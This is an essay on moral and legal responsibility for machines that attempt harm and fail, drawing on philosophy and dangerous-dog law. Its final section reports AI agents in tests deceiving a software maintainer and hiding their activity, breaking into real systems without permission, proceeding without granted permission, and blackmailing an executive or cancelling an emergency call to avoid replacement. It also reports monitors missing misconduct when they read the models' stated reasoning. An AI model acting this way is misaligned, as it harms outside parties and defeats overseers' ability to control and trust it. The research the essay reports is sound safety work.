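The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we would for a falling stone. We can rely on its design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. We do this when we play chess against a computer. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further question whether it really has beliefs and desires.

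People sometimes take this stance on very little evidence. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a robot's neutral face as more negative after hearing that it behaved badly. Dennett's test is stricter, because the predictions have to come true. If the man correctly predicts where the robot will be on a fourth evening by asking how it could best knock him over, and no simpler theory predicts it as well, Dennett would say that the robot wants him to fall.

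Ward and colleagues define an agent in similarly functional terms, as a system that would adapt its behaviour to relevant changes in its environment. They admit that this definition is very broad. It arguably includes a thermostat, which turns the heating on to warm the room and would leave it off if the room were sure to be warm anyway, but nobody resents a thermostat. A home robot is much more sophisticated, so it makes more sense to say that it tries to do things, but people can also try to do something without being responsible for it. A two-year-old may push his brother over deliberately, and his parents won't consider him as blameworthy as an adult who did the same.

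One reason to excuse the robot is that it may not understand what it is doing. It can predict a fall and assign it a probability without grasping why falling downstairs is bad for the man. Another is that it may have no will, good or ill. Strawson thought that we resent ill will and indifference, but indifference is a fault only in someone who is capable of caring. A robot that treats a man's fall as a step in its cleaning may be indifferent only in the way a rockfall is.

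It may also be unable to answer for itself. If the man asks why it pushed him, it may well produce a fluent reply, but he wants it to recognise that his safety was a reason not to push him. Hörnle is fairly optimistic about this. She suggests that blaming a robot could make sense if it understood what people regard as right and wrong, and why, and adapted its behaviour accordingly, even if it didn't know what being hurt feels like. In her view, this ability would distinguish advanced robots from animals, young children and people with severe mental illness, whom the law doesn't hold criminally liable.

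This seems the most useful of the three standards, because we can partly test it. A robot that apologises for the push and then leaves a basket in a dark doorway hasn't understood the complaint. It would have a better claim to understanding if it became more careful with kettles and doorways as well as stairs. Strawson's question would still remain, because a machine could follow the reasons perfectly without caring about anyone. If blame requires caring, it isn't clear that any test of behaviour would settle whether the robot can be blamed.

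### Responsibility gaps

If the robot isn't a fitting target of blame, there may be no person who is either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this can happen with machines that learn. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine because they can control it and know roughly what it will do. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. He called the result a responsibility gap.

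Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if a weapon chooses to kill people who have surrendered, its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, the commanding officer didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical. John Danaher later described a "retribution gap". When a robot kills someone, people will want to punish whoever deserves it, but possibly nobody does, and they may punish a scapegoat instead.

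One objection is that unpredictable behaviour may itself be foreseeable. A company may not know what its robot will learn, but it can know that the robot will learn something and will be used in a house with stairs. Hörnle discusses whether merely exposing people to such a machine could count as criminal negligence. She thinks treating it that way might be reasonable while the machines are new, but in the long run she would prefer strict licensing and compensation to punishing people for developing robots that learn. That seems sensible when makers have tested their robots thoroughly, but it is a poor reason to excuse a maker that has already heard about two collisions at the top of a staircase.

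A failed attempt can widen the gap in responsibility. Suppose the robot planned the fall by itself and its maker was grossly careless. If the man had died, prosecutors could have considered charging someone with manslaughter. Because he is unhurt, they can't, and in England carelessness isn't enough to convict someone of an attempt. The robot did try to make him fall, but courts don't put robots on trial, so nobody could be convicted of the attempt.

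### Punishing the robot

One proposed solution is to put the robot on trial. Bar News describes three models of criminal responsibility proposed by Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor:

- In *perpetration by another*, the AI is an innocent tool. The nephew who orders the robot to push his uncle commits the crime, as he would if he had persuaded a small child to do it.
- In the *natural-probable-consequence* model, programmers or users who meant no harm can be liable for an offence that was a natural and probable result of their conduct. This is close to criminal negligence.
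- In the *direct* model, the AI itself is liable if it performed the forbidden act with the required state of mind. Hallevy sees no difference in principle between its liability and a human's.

Supporters of the direct model often point to corporations. The United States Supreme Court held in 1909 that a corporation could be criminally responsible, although it has no body or mind apart from those of the people in it. But a corporation owns money that a court can take, and its directors and employees can understand the verdict. According to Bar News, an AI is unlikely to own anything. Unless it has a will to live, destroying it is unlikely to affect it as a death sentence affects a person. It also probably can't connect its punishment with what it did wrong.

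Deterrence doesn't transfer easily to robots either. Hörnle points out that a threat of punishment works on someone who knows the rule and is tempted to break it. A robot that recognises the rule and gives it enough weight needs no threat, and an engineer can correct a robot that fails to do so. But she does think public condemnation of a robot might push its makers to be more careful.

Punishment is also a way of telling the victim that someone wronged him, and that what happened wasn't bad luck or his own mistake. This could matter to the man on the stairs, who may have spent three evenings wondering whether he was standing in the wrong place. But he could learn the same thing from a competent investigation. Hörnle herself wonders whether the public would see a trial that ended without any real penalty as pointless, or even a travesty.

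The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch have probably given the most careful defence of punishing AI, though they ultimately rejected the idea. They argued that it would be coherent, since the law already punishes corporations and sometimes convicts people without proof of a guilty mind. It might also deter developers and express condemnation. But it would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks, so they preferred modest changes to the criminal law for people, along with broader civil liability.

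Their conclusion seems right for the robot on the stairs. Retraining it or removing it from the house would protect the man at least as well as convicting it. If he also wants someone to answer for what happened, a conviction the robot couldn't understand would be a poor substitute.

### The people behind the robot

The nephew is the easiest case. Hörnle notes that someone who uses a robot to commit a crime is liable in the same way as someone who uses a gun, however intelligent the robot is. If the nephew ordered the robot to push his uncle downstairs, he is in the same position as Pat, whose shot missed. The robot being too light doesn't excuse him if he thought it was heavy enough.

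The maker's case depends more on what it should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* includes a way to measure blame for carelessness. They start with how much more likely an agent's choice made a bad result than an available alternative would have, then reduce the blame if the alternative was costly:

degree of blame = (increase in probability) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

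*N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. Suppose the maker hears about the second evening and does nothing, which leaves a 5% chance that the man will fall within a month. A software update to keep the robot away from stairs would cut this to 1%. If the update costs 20 units more than doing nothing, and *N* is 100, the maker's degree of blame is the 0.04 reduction in risk multiplied by (100 − 20)/100, which is 0.032.

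The calculation matters because it uses only what was likely beforehand, so the maker gets the same score whether or not the man falls. The exact number isn't important, and nobody could measure these quantities so precisely. The maker also can't lower its score by being ignorant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who gives a patient a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have known if he had read the warnings. A maker that doesn't read its customers' complaints is in much the same position.

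Several parties may share the fault. Barez asks whether the blame for an injury should fall on the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the firm that trained the AI. Each might say that it expected one of the others to deal with the stairs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. A fisherman who correctly expects the rest to overfish gets little blame, because his own restraint would hardly help. But the group could have saved the fish, so it is almost fully to blame. In some responsibility gaps, too, there may be plenty of fault but no agreed way to divide it.

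One response is to hold companies liable as a whole. Hörnle describes a proposal by Thomas Weigend to punish corporations for harm done by their robots, but only if people acting for the corporation were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them. This would help when investigators can tell that a company was careless but can't identify which engineer was responsible. Compensation for injuries is handled separately, mostly under product liability.

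Owners have duties too, although we shouldn't expect too much of them. Hörnle asks how users are supposed to supervise a robot that keeps learning and makes decisions they can't follow. The man had no reason to expect a collision on the first evening, but by the fourth he can tell, without understanding the software, that the robot runs into people at the top of the stairs. If he leaves it on while a friend is staying in the spare room, without warning her, he will share the blame for any harm it does to her.

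## The dog that lunges and misses: repeated attempts and the capacity to harm

A dog runs at a jogger on a public footpath, and she gets behind a gate just before it reaches her. A month later it lunges at a postman on the pavement, who holds it off with his bag. Neither is hurt. Hardly anyone would say that the dog deserves punishment, since it doesn't know that biting people is wrong, but its owner would be foolish to let it out again without a lead.

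Courts can restrain a dog that lunges and misses without finding it guilty of anything. Dangerous-dog law is therefore a useful model for the case of the man on the stairs. He has narrowly escaped the robot three times, but the robot may not be something we can appropriately blame.

### How a court restrains a dog it doesn't blame

In California, a court could declare the dog "potentially dangerous" for the two lunges, without anyone having to establish what the dog wanted. Section 31602 of the California Legislature's *Food and Agricultural Code* covers a dog that has twice in the past 36 months, without provocation, forced somebody to take "a defensive action" to avoid being hurt. Both incidents must have happened away from the owner's property. The jogger's gate and the postman's bag would count as defensive actions.

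In California, a dog meets the definition after one unprovoked bite but only after two misses. Outcomes therefore still count, but this need not reflect what the dog deserves. A bite is better evidence than a miss of what a dog will do next, because some dogs that rush at people are only bluffing.

The hearing is a civil case without a jury, and the judge has to find only that the dog more likely than not meets the definition. An officer can seize the dog before the hearing if they have good reason to think it is an immediate threat. If the judge declares it potentially dangerous, the owner must keep it indoors or in a yard that keeps the dog in and children out. Anywhere else, it must be on a lead and under a responsible adult's control.

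A court can't declare a dog dangerous for hurting someone who was tormenting it, or for defending a person nearby from an attack. These exceptions look like excuses, but they also make sense if the court is trying to predict what the dog will do. When a dog snaps at a boy who is pulling its tail, that is little evidence of how it will treat people who leave it alone.

The restrictions end and the dog comes off the list if it causes no further trouble for 36 months. The authorities can remove it sooner if the owner shows that the risk has fallen, for example through training. But if the dog keeps lunging at people after its owner has been notified of the listing, it counts as "vicious". The authorities may destroy a vicious dog if its release would be a significant threat to the public, so in principle they could destroy one that has never injured anyone.

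A single lunge that misses can meet the British test. Under section 10(3) of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, a dog is dangerously out of control on any occasion when there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that it will injure someone, "whether or not it actually does so". According to the government's guidance, *Controlling your dog in public*, the law applies even in the owner's home.

*Reasonable grounds* (Bezant-Gahan, 2022) describes a High Court case about a dog called Piglet, which had injured two cyclists in Oxford while on a lead. Police seized it six days after the second attack. Its owner argued that it wasn't out of control, because it was calm and on a lead when they seized it. Mrs Justice Lang ruled against him. She held that the officer could rely on the dog's earlier behaviour, and that a powerful dog can be out of control on a lead because the person holding it may not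 be strong enough to control it. The officer didn't have to think another injury was more likely than not.

That low threshold is reasonable when the aim is to protect people. A 10% chance that a dog will maul a child is a good reason to keep it in kennels for a few weeks, but nobody should go to prison because there is a 10% chance he committed a crime.

British courts can also impose milder measures than destroying the dog. According to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*, a court can order the owner to muzzle the dog, keep it on a lead, keep it out of certain places or, if it is male and neutering would make it less dangerous, have it neutered. The court can also order that the dog be destroyed if the owner fails to control it. In Scotland, an owner may receive a Dog Control Notice, which mygov.scot's *Train and control your dog* lists separately from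 going to court.

A court can order a dog's destruction even if nobody is guilty of an offence. In *Henderson v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2018), the police had asked a magistrates' court to order the destruction of a dog named Olive under a section of the Act headed "Destruction orders otherwise than on a conviction".

The owner's punishment, however, depends heavily on the outcome. The maximum prison sentence is six months if the dog is out of control, five years if it injures someone and 14 years if it kills someone. Two equally careless owners can therefore face very different sentences if only one of the postmen their dogs attacked had a bag to block the bite. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) explains that prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner knew of the danger, although someone in charge of a dog isn't guilty if it got out of control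 solely because of what another person did.

An injury also affects what happens to the dog. The court must order the dog's destruction after an injury unless satisfied that it isn't a danger to the public, but has discretion after a miss. In both cases the court is deciding how dangerous the dog is, and the injury changes only what the court presumes at the start.

The Californian rule would not cover the robot on the stairs even if it were a dog, because everything happened inside its owner's house. The rule also requires a "defensive action", and a man who keeps his footing without grabbing the banister may not have taken one. The British rule has neither limit, and by the third evening a reasonable person at the top of those stairs would probably expect to get hurt, as that rule requires.

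### Robots as animals

In the Middle Ages, a town might put a pig on trial for biting a child. Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told WIRED that these trials had juries and defence lawyers, and that courts acquitted some animals and sentenced others to death. Officials also went into the countryside to shout a summons at insects.

An execution and a modern destruction order have much the same effect on the pig, but the two courts act for different reasons, so different facts should change their decisions. If the farmer builds a better sty, that addresses the modern court's worry that the pig will harm another child, but it doesn't answer the earlier court's charge of murder.

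Darling thinks that people who want to hold robots accountable are repeating the medieval mistake of putting animals on trial. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she points out that lawmakers have dealt with the ox that wanders into the street and gores somebody since the earliest known laws, and that they have always found a human to take responsibility. For a robot, she would look to its manufacturer or trainer. In a passage from her book quoted by InsideHook, she says she doesn't propose copying animal law exactly. She argues that there are alternatives to turning machines into moral agents.

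In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues suggested that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, like the owner of a domesticated animal. A follow-up paper from the same group used dangerous dogs as a model for banning or restricting dangerous robots.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They agree that makers and owners should be liable, but only because robots are manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable. A dog's owner trains an animal that already exists, whereas people design a robot's body and write its software as well as training it. John Danaher defends the comparison in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He doubts that anyone fully understands a modern robot, and he denies that understanding something makes us responsible for what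 it does. For example, scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for its behavior.

Danaher is right about the worm, but Johnson and Verdicchio have the better argument about control. The scientists didn't make the worm, and they can't change every worm. A robot's maker can update the software on all its robots, so it bears more responsibility than a dog breeder.

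Danaher gives the example of José Delgado, a neuroscientist who put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio control to stop it charging at him. We could require every dog owner to carry a similar device, and Danaher thinks the main reason we don't is that it would be cruel. If he is right, and if robots can't suffer, that objection doesn't apply to robots, so we can demand much more control from their owners and makers than from dog owners.

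We can also act on weaker evidence. The California Legislature's *Potentially dangerous and vicious dogs* (2025), a bill that a committee held back in August 2025, would have required "clear and convincing evidence" before a court declared a dog vicious or ordered its death. The case for this stricter standard, whatever its merits for dogs, depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the man switches off his robot for a week and the technician finds nothing wrong, he has lost only some cleaning.

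In one respect, the comparison with dogs makes robots look easier to judge than they are. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can usually recognise a growl, but no one has learned to spot a warning in a robot that stands still on a landing. The man therefore has to rely on what it does over several evenings.

### What three evenings can show

Suppose that, before anything happened, there was a 1% chance that the robot had a goal that required hurting the man. Otherwise, any bump would be due to a fault. The odds of a harmful goal were therefore 1 to 99. Suppose also that a bump like the ones on the stairs is ten times likelier if the robot has the harmful goal than if it has a fault. By Bayes' theorem, each bump multiplies the odds by ten:

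| Bumps | Odds of a harmful goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 10/109, or about 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 100/199, or about 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 1,000/1,099, or about 91% |

An accident is still by far the best explanation after one bump, but a poor one after three. The calculation holds even though the man hasn't been injured.

The starting figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the initial chance of a harmful goal was one in 10,000, three bumps raise it to only about 9%. If each bump is only three times as likely under the harmful goal, the original 1% rises to about 21%. Someone who has seen three bumps and feels certain the robot is malicious is probably assuming that robots very rarely bump into people by accident.

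The man should also count the evenings when nothing happened. Suppose a harmful robot would run into him half the times they meet at the top of the stairs, and a faulty one 5% of the times. Each meeting without a collision multiplies the odds that the robot is harmful by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so four of them reduce the 91% probability to about 44%. California's rule for taking a dog off the list after 36 months is a rough version of the same idea. But a quiet evening is evidence only if the robot had an opportunity to run into him, so he would learn very little from a month with a gate across the landing.

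Multiplying by ten each time also assumes that the bumps are independent given their cause, so that if the robot is merely faulty, one bump doesn't make the next more likely. A stuck sensor breaks this assumption. Suppose that one faulty robot in ten has a stuck sensor, which makes it run into people as often as a harmful robot would, and that the other nine never do. The first bump is still ten times more likely from a harmful robot than from a faulty one, but it also shows that the robot, if faulty, has a stuck sensor. From then on, a faulty robot is as likely to bump into him as a harmful one, so the second and third bumps add no evidence and the probability stays at 9%.

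If the stuck sensor made the robot hit him every evening, while a robot that meant harm would wait for a good moment, further bumps would begin to count as evidence of the fault. California is sensible to require two separate occasions for similar reasons, because a dog that goes for two joggers in the same minute may have been frightened only once.

The robot on the stairs didn't do the same thing three times, though. A stuck front camera could explain a series of identical head-on collisions, but it wouldn't lead us to expect the robot to wait until the man's hands are full or to come from the side next time. A later bump by a different method is new evidence again, and it may be worth more than a factor of ten if the change makes a fall more likely.

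This is easy to exaggerate, because after any three bumps someone could find something that had changed, such as the day of the week or the man's clothes. The evidence is much stronger if the technician writes down beforehand what a robot trying to knock the man over would do next, and the robot then does it.

A changed method also fits a misread task, such as taking the laundry basket. Suppose that the initial chances were 1% for a harmful goal, 9% for a misread task and 90% for a sensor fault, and that each evening's behaviour is ten times likelier under either of the first two explanations than under a fault. The relative weights after three evenings are 1 × 1,000, 9 × 1,000 and 90:

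| | Before | After three evenings |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful goal** | 1% | 10% |
| **Misread task** | 9% | 89% |
| **Sensor fault** | 90% | 1% |

The three evenings almost rule out a faulty sensor, but we know no more than before about which of the two goals the robot has. The technician would still have to test for that. The man can protect himself without waiting for the result, because in this example there is a 99% chance that the robot has a goal that will bring it back to him at the top of the stairs.

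### What the extra 45 kilograms change

A hamster may bite every time someone picks it up, and nobody calls the police. How much harm to expect depends on more than how often something tries:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of the injury

The robot's three failures in three attempts are weak evidence about the middle term, its chance of success. If it had a 63% chance of knocking the man over on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of success is therefore about 63%. To bring that bound below 10%, he would need 29 failures and no successes. To bring it below 1%, he would need 299, collected in tests that don't put him at risk.

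Even those figures hold only if the robot is equally likely to cause harm on each attempt. A robot that learns from its failures may become more likely to succeed, so its early misses can make it look safer than it is.

Physics is more informative than counting here. Suppose the robot rolls into an 80-kilogram man at one metre per second and they move on together. By conservation of momentum, he starts moving at 25/105 metres per second, or about 0.24. To stop himself without stepping, he has to be able to press his feet down at a point far enough in front of his centre of gravity. The distance is roughly

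speed × √(height of his centre of gravity / gravitational acceleration)

If his centre of gravity is a metre above the floor, this is about 8 centimetres. His toes reach perhaps 12 centimetres in front of his centre of gravity, so he sways and recovers.

The planned 70-kilogram robot would set him moving at 70/150 metres per second, or about 0.47, which makes the distance about 15 centimetres. That is beyond his toes, so he would have to step forward, towards the staircase in front of him.

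This crude model ignores how fast he reacts and whether the robot's motors keep pushing, but it shows why a robot 2.8 times as heavy can be much more than 2.8 times as dangerous. A push has no effect until it passes a certain strength, and then he falls. The same model gives about 11 centimetres if the present robot runs into his 45-kilogram mother, who probably has smaller feet, so the robot he calls harmless may be dangerous to her.

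A heavier robot could also make the injury worse, for example by coming down the stairs on top of him. With one attempt a month and some invented figures for the rest, the expected harm might look like this:

| | Chance of a fall | Days of recovery after a fall | Expected days of recovery per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25-kilogram robot** | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| **70-kilogram robot** | 40% | 75 | 30 |

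In this example the software is the same and the robot tries exactly as often, but the expected harm is thirty times greater.

Because the terms multiply, the man can protect himself by reducing any of them. Dog owners already do this. A muzzle stops most lunges from succeeding, keeping the dog out of the playground removes some opportunities to lunge, and neutering a male dog may make it less inclined to lunge. Similarly, a gate on the landing would make the robot's attempts less likely to succeed, and retraining the robot would reduce the number of attempts.

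But a gate shouldn't lead us to call the robot itself safe. 6 Pump Court's *Stuart Jessop represents Kent Police in judicial review of Dangerous Dogs Destruction* reports an English case about a pit bull, where the court held that the test of danger to public safety concerned the dog itself and not whatever "might control or minimise the risk it represents". California is more flexible, since an owner's precautions can get a dog off the list early. For robots, the English approach seems better. The maker should first find out whether the robot tries to knock people over, and then consider whether a gate would stop it, because another customer may use the same software without a gate.

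### Every copy of the software

When a terrier bites a postman, the people next door have little reason to lock up their own terrier. The man's neighbours should be more worried if they have bought the same robot, because if its software contains a plan that requires a person to fall, every copy contains it, and their robot may act on it when someone gets in the way of its cleaning.

How worried the neighbours should be depends on where the cause lies. Suppose there is a 91% chance that the man's robot has a harmful goal, and an 80% chance that, if it does, the goal comes from the software that all the robots share. Then there is at least about a 73% chance (0.91 × 0.80) that the neighbours' robot has it too. A loose cable or the nephew's order would be a problem in one house only, although software that carries out such an order is a problem everywhere. Robots that keep learning in their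 owners' homes may also come to differ, so a habit that one has learned is weaker evidence about the others.

The maker can test this by loading the man's software into another robot and sending it up a staircase towards a dummy. If the second robot behaves the same way, the first robot's cables probably aren't at fault.

A small risk from each robot also becomes a large one when there are many copies. Suppose that each robot makes one attempt a week, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a fall. A household with one robot could expect a fall about once every 19 years, but a maker that has sold 20,000 robots should expect 20 falls every week. The maker therefore can't reasonably ignore the risk, even if an owner may reasonably accept it.

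The maker can learn much faster than any owner. The man knows of only three bumps, but the maker may have records from 20,000 landings. It should be careful about treating these as independent evidence of a harmful goal, because an error in the robots' mapping software could send all of them into people. Reports from many houses therefore make a loose cable an unlikely cause, but they don't show that any robot is trying to hurt someone. Whether the cause is a software error or a harmful goal, the maker has to correct every copy.

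Lawmakers disagree about whether to judge dogs by breed or type. After a series of fatal and serious attacks, the British government announced in September 2023 that it would ban the XL Bully type. Mrs Justice Lang, who also decided Piglet's case, upheld the ban in December 2024, according to the Francis Taylor Building's *Judicial Review Challenge to XL Bully Ban Dismissed* (2024). California, with one exception, forbids cities and counties to single out a breed in their dog-control programmes.

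The obvious objection to a breed ban is that dogs of the same type have different temperaments, owners and upbringings, so a gentle one suffers for what others did. This objection is much weaker against restraining a whole line of robots, because two copies of the same software are more alike than any two dogs, and a gentle robot doesn't suffer if its maker switches it off for an update.

The planned successor would be another copy in a stronger body. If it runs the same software, we should expect it to try to cause harm about as often as the present robot does. But we can infer almost nothing about its chance of success from the present robot's failures, because the present robot was too light to succeed.

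### The objection that the robot is too weak

The man's brother may think the robot isn't worth worrying about. It has run into a grown man three times and couldn't move him. Plenty of people keep a small terrier that hates the postman, and they don't put it in kennels.

This is a weak excuse, because an attacker's culpability depends mainly on what he thought he could do, even if he was too frail to do it. But the brother could say that he is talking about danger, and he would have a point. A toy robot that weighs 300 grams and always will can charge at people's ankles every day without much risk to anyone. Restricting a robot also makes it less useful. A robot that can't use the stairs can't carry the laundry up them, and a man with a bad back might sensibly prefer to put up with the occasional bump.

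The usual reply is that weakness only postpones the danger. A puppy that snaps at children's faces does little damage, but a sensible owner trains it straight away because it will soon have an adult dog's jaws. A puppy takes months to grow, whereas a maker can install the same software in a heavier robot in an afternoon. People who had learned to ignore the small robot may not get out of the way of the large one.

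The robot can also become dangerous without a new body. It may meet the man's mother on the landing, or the man himself when he has flu and is unsteady on his feet, or it may be carrying a kettle.

This reply assumes that something will change, so it doesn't apply to the 300-gram toy if nobody will ever reuse its software. Nor should we treat every feeble attempt as a future disaster. But before relying on a robot's weakness, we should ask what keeps it weak and who could change that. The robot on the stairs is weak because of its weight, which its maker has already decided to change.

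The brother also overlooks that a technician can study the robot's failures with little risk to anyone while it is too light to knock the man over. The maker should use that time to find out what caused the three bumps, because if a 70-kilogram robot had the same fault, the maker might not discover it until the robot had knocked the man down the stairs.

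## Software agents whose harmful attempts were stopped

In late July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, refused the code.

This agent was a language model that could run commands and use the internet, and it was working through a long task without a person approving each step. Unlike a robot, it had no body, so the harm at issue is mostly to computer systems and the people who rely on them. It is still a real case of a machine attempting harm and failing, and the people running it could read a transcript of what it did.

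### A maintainer says no

The agent was being tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies what advanced AI models can do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent had to find a protected piece of data in a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

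Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The nine runs are not nine independent pieces of evidence, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view.

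Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so to solve the exercise. In Ashton's terms, that would be means-end intent, as when a robot makes a man fall so that it can finish cleaning. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

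The agent persisted after the public warning, editing its earlier activity to look harmless and considering starting again under a new identity. A member of the public who suspected the code ran it only inside an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. In that respect the agent is similar to Pat, who failed because the victim happened to move.

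AISI accepts part of the responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. But some agents did so even when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly. So although AISI was partly at fault, the attacks are also evidence about the agents' own tendencies.

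### What the agent took to be real

Grace thought the sugar was poison. The agent may have made a different mistake and thought real people were characters in an exercise, though AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed. If it did think so, its actions are harder to call attempted harm, because tricking a fictional maintainer hurts nobody.

Better evidence about the same model comes from an attack that nobody stopped in time. In another hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the attack, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation. In September 2026, after a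 longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on its statements.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, but with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up on publishing the package altogether only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

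Ward and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which an observer changes one fact and sees whether the agent changes what it does. If Mythos 5 had been acting on the belief that everything was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have affected its behavior more. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The model resembles a man who shoots at a figure in a field at dusk, sees it move, and tells himself it is a scarecrow blowing in the wind. He intends to hit the figure but has made little effort to find out what it is.

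Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it its answer was a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13%). But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak hints. Anthropic hasn't yet published a similar assessment of AISI's transcripts, so we can't assume that the agent that pressured the maintainer reasoned the same way.

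A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Making the company look more real had no effect in replays. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction to keep out cut it to zero. Both models broke into somebody's system, but they need different remedies.

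Reading an agent's stated reasons can also make its conduct look better than it was. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an automated monitor meant to catch unusually reckless behaviour, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about half of them. A technician studying the robot on the stairs would do better to look at its movements before reading its explanation of them.

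OpenAI describes a case in which one of its models broke into a real website, apparently by accident. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had given the model a fictional target whose name happened to match the real site's, and the test had internet access when it should not have. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. If so, this successful attack reflects a less worrying state of mind than the one that the maintainer stopped. But Anthropic gave much the same explanation for its own models in July and later withdrew it.

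### Attempts that could not have succeeded

Some tests simulate the agent's targets, so an attack can't hurt anyone. OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model describes outside tests of this kind, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on the maintainers of public software projects. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.

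How often a model completes an attack depends on how often it tries and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose that one model completes a simulated attack in 30% of runs and another in 6%. If both tried in 40% of runs, and the first succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the second in 15%, they would be equally willing to attack, even though the first completed attacks five times as often.

Socket also reports that, in outside tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without receiving it. Skill is a less likely explanation for this finding, because an agent that asks has at least registered that permission matters. But in tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do anything destructive or unauthorised. Both results could be right, because an agent that is careful in office work may still be reckless in a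 hacking exercise.

An English court would judge a defendant like Shivpuri, who thought the harmless vegetable matter in his suitcase was an illegal drug, on the facts as he believed them to be. By the same rule, a simulated attack should count fully against an agent that believed the simulation was real. It should count for much less if the agent knew that nothing was real, just as an actor who knowingly fires blanks at a colleague is not charged with attempted murder.

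In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful act to pursue its goals or protect itself. The models were in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, none of the models attempted blackmail.

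In one version, the executive was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Five of the ten models whose results Anthropic reported cancelled it in more than 80% of runs. The researchers call this setup "extremely contrived", and in all their scenarios they deliberately closed off the harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal. The results therefore show what these models could do when they had no harmless option, but provide little evidence of how often they would be in that situation.

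In another 500 runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 21.4% of runs, it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. In 64.8% of runs, it wrote that it was being tested, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. It gave no verdict in the rest. This suggests that a test could make a model seem safer than it is.

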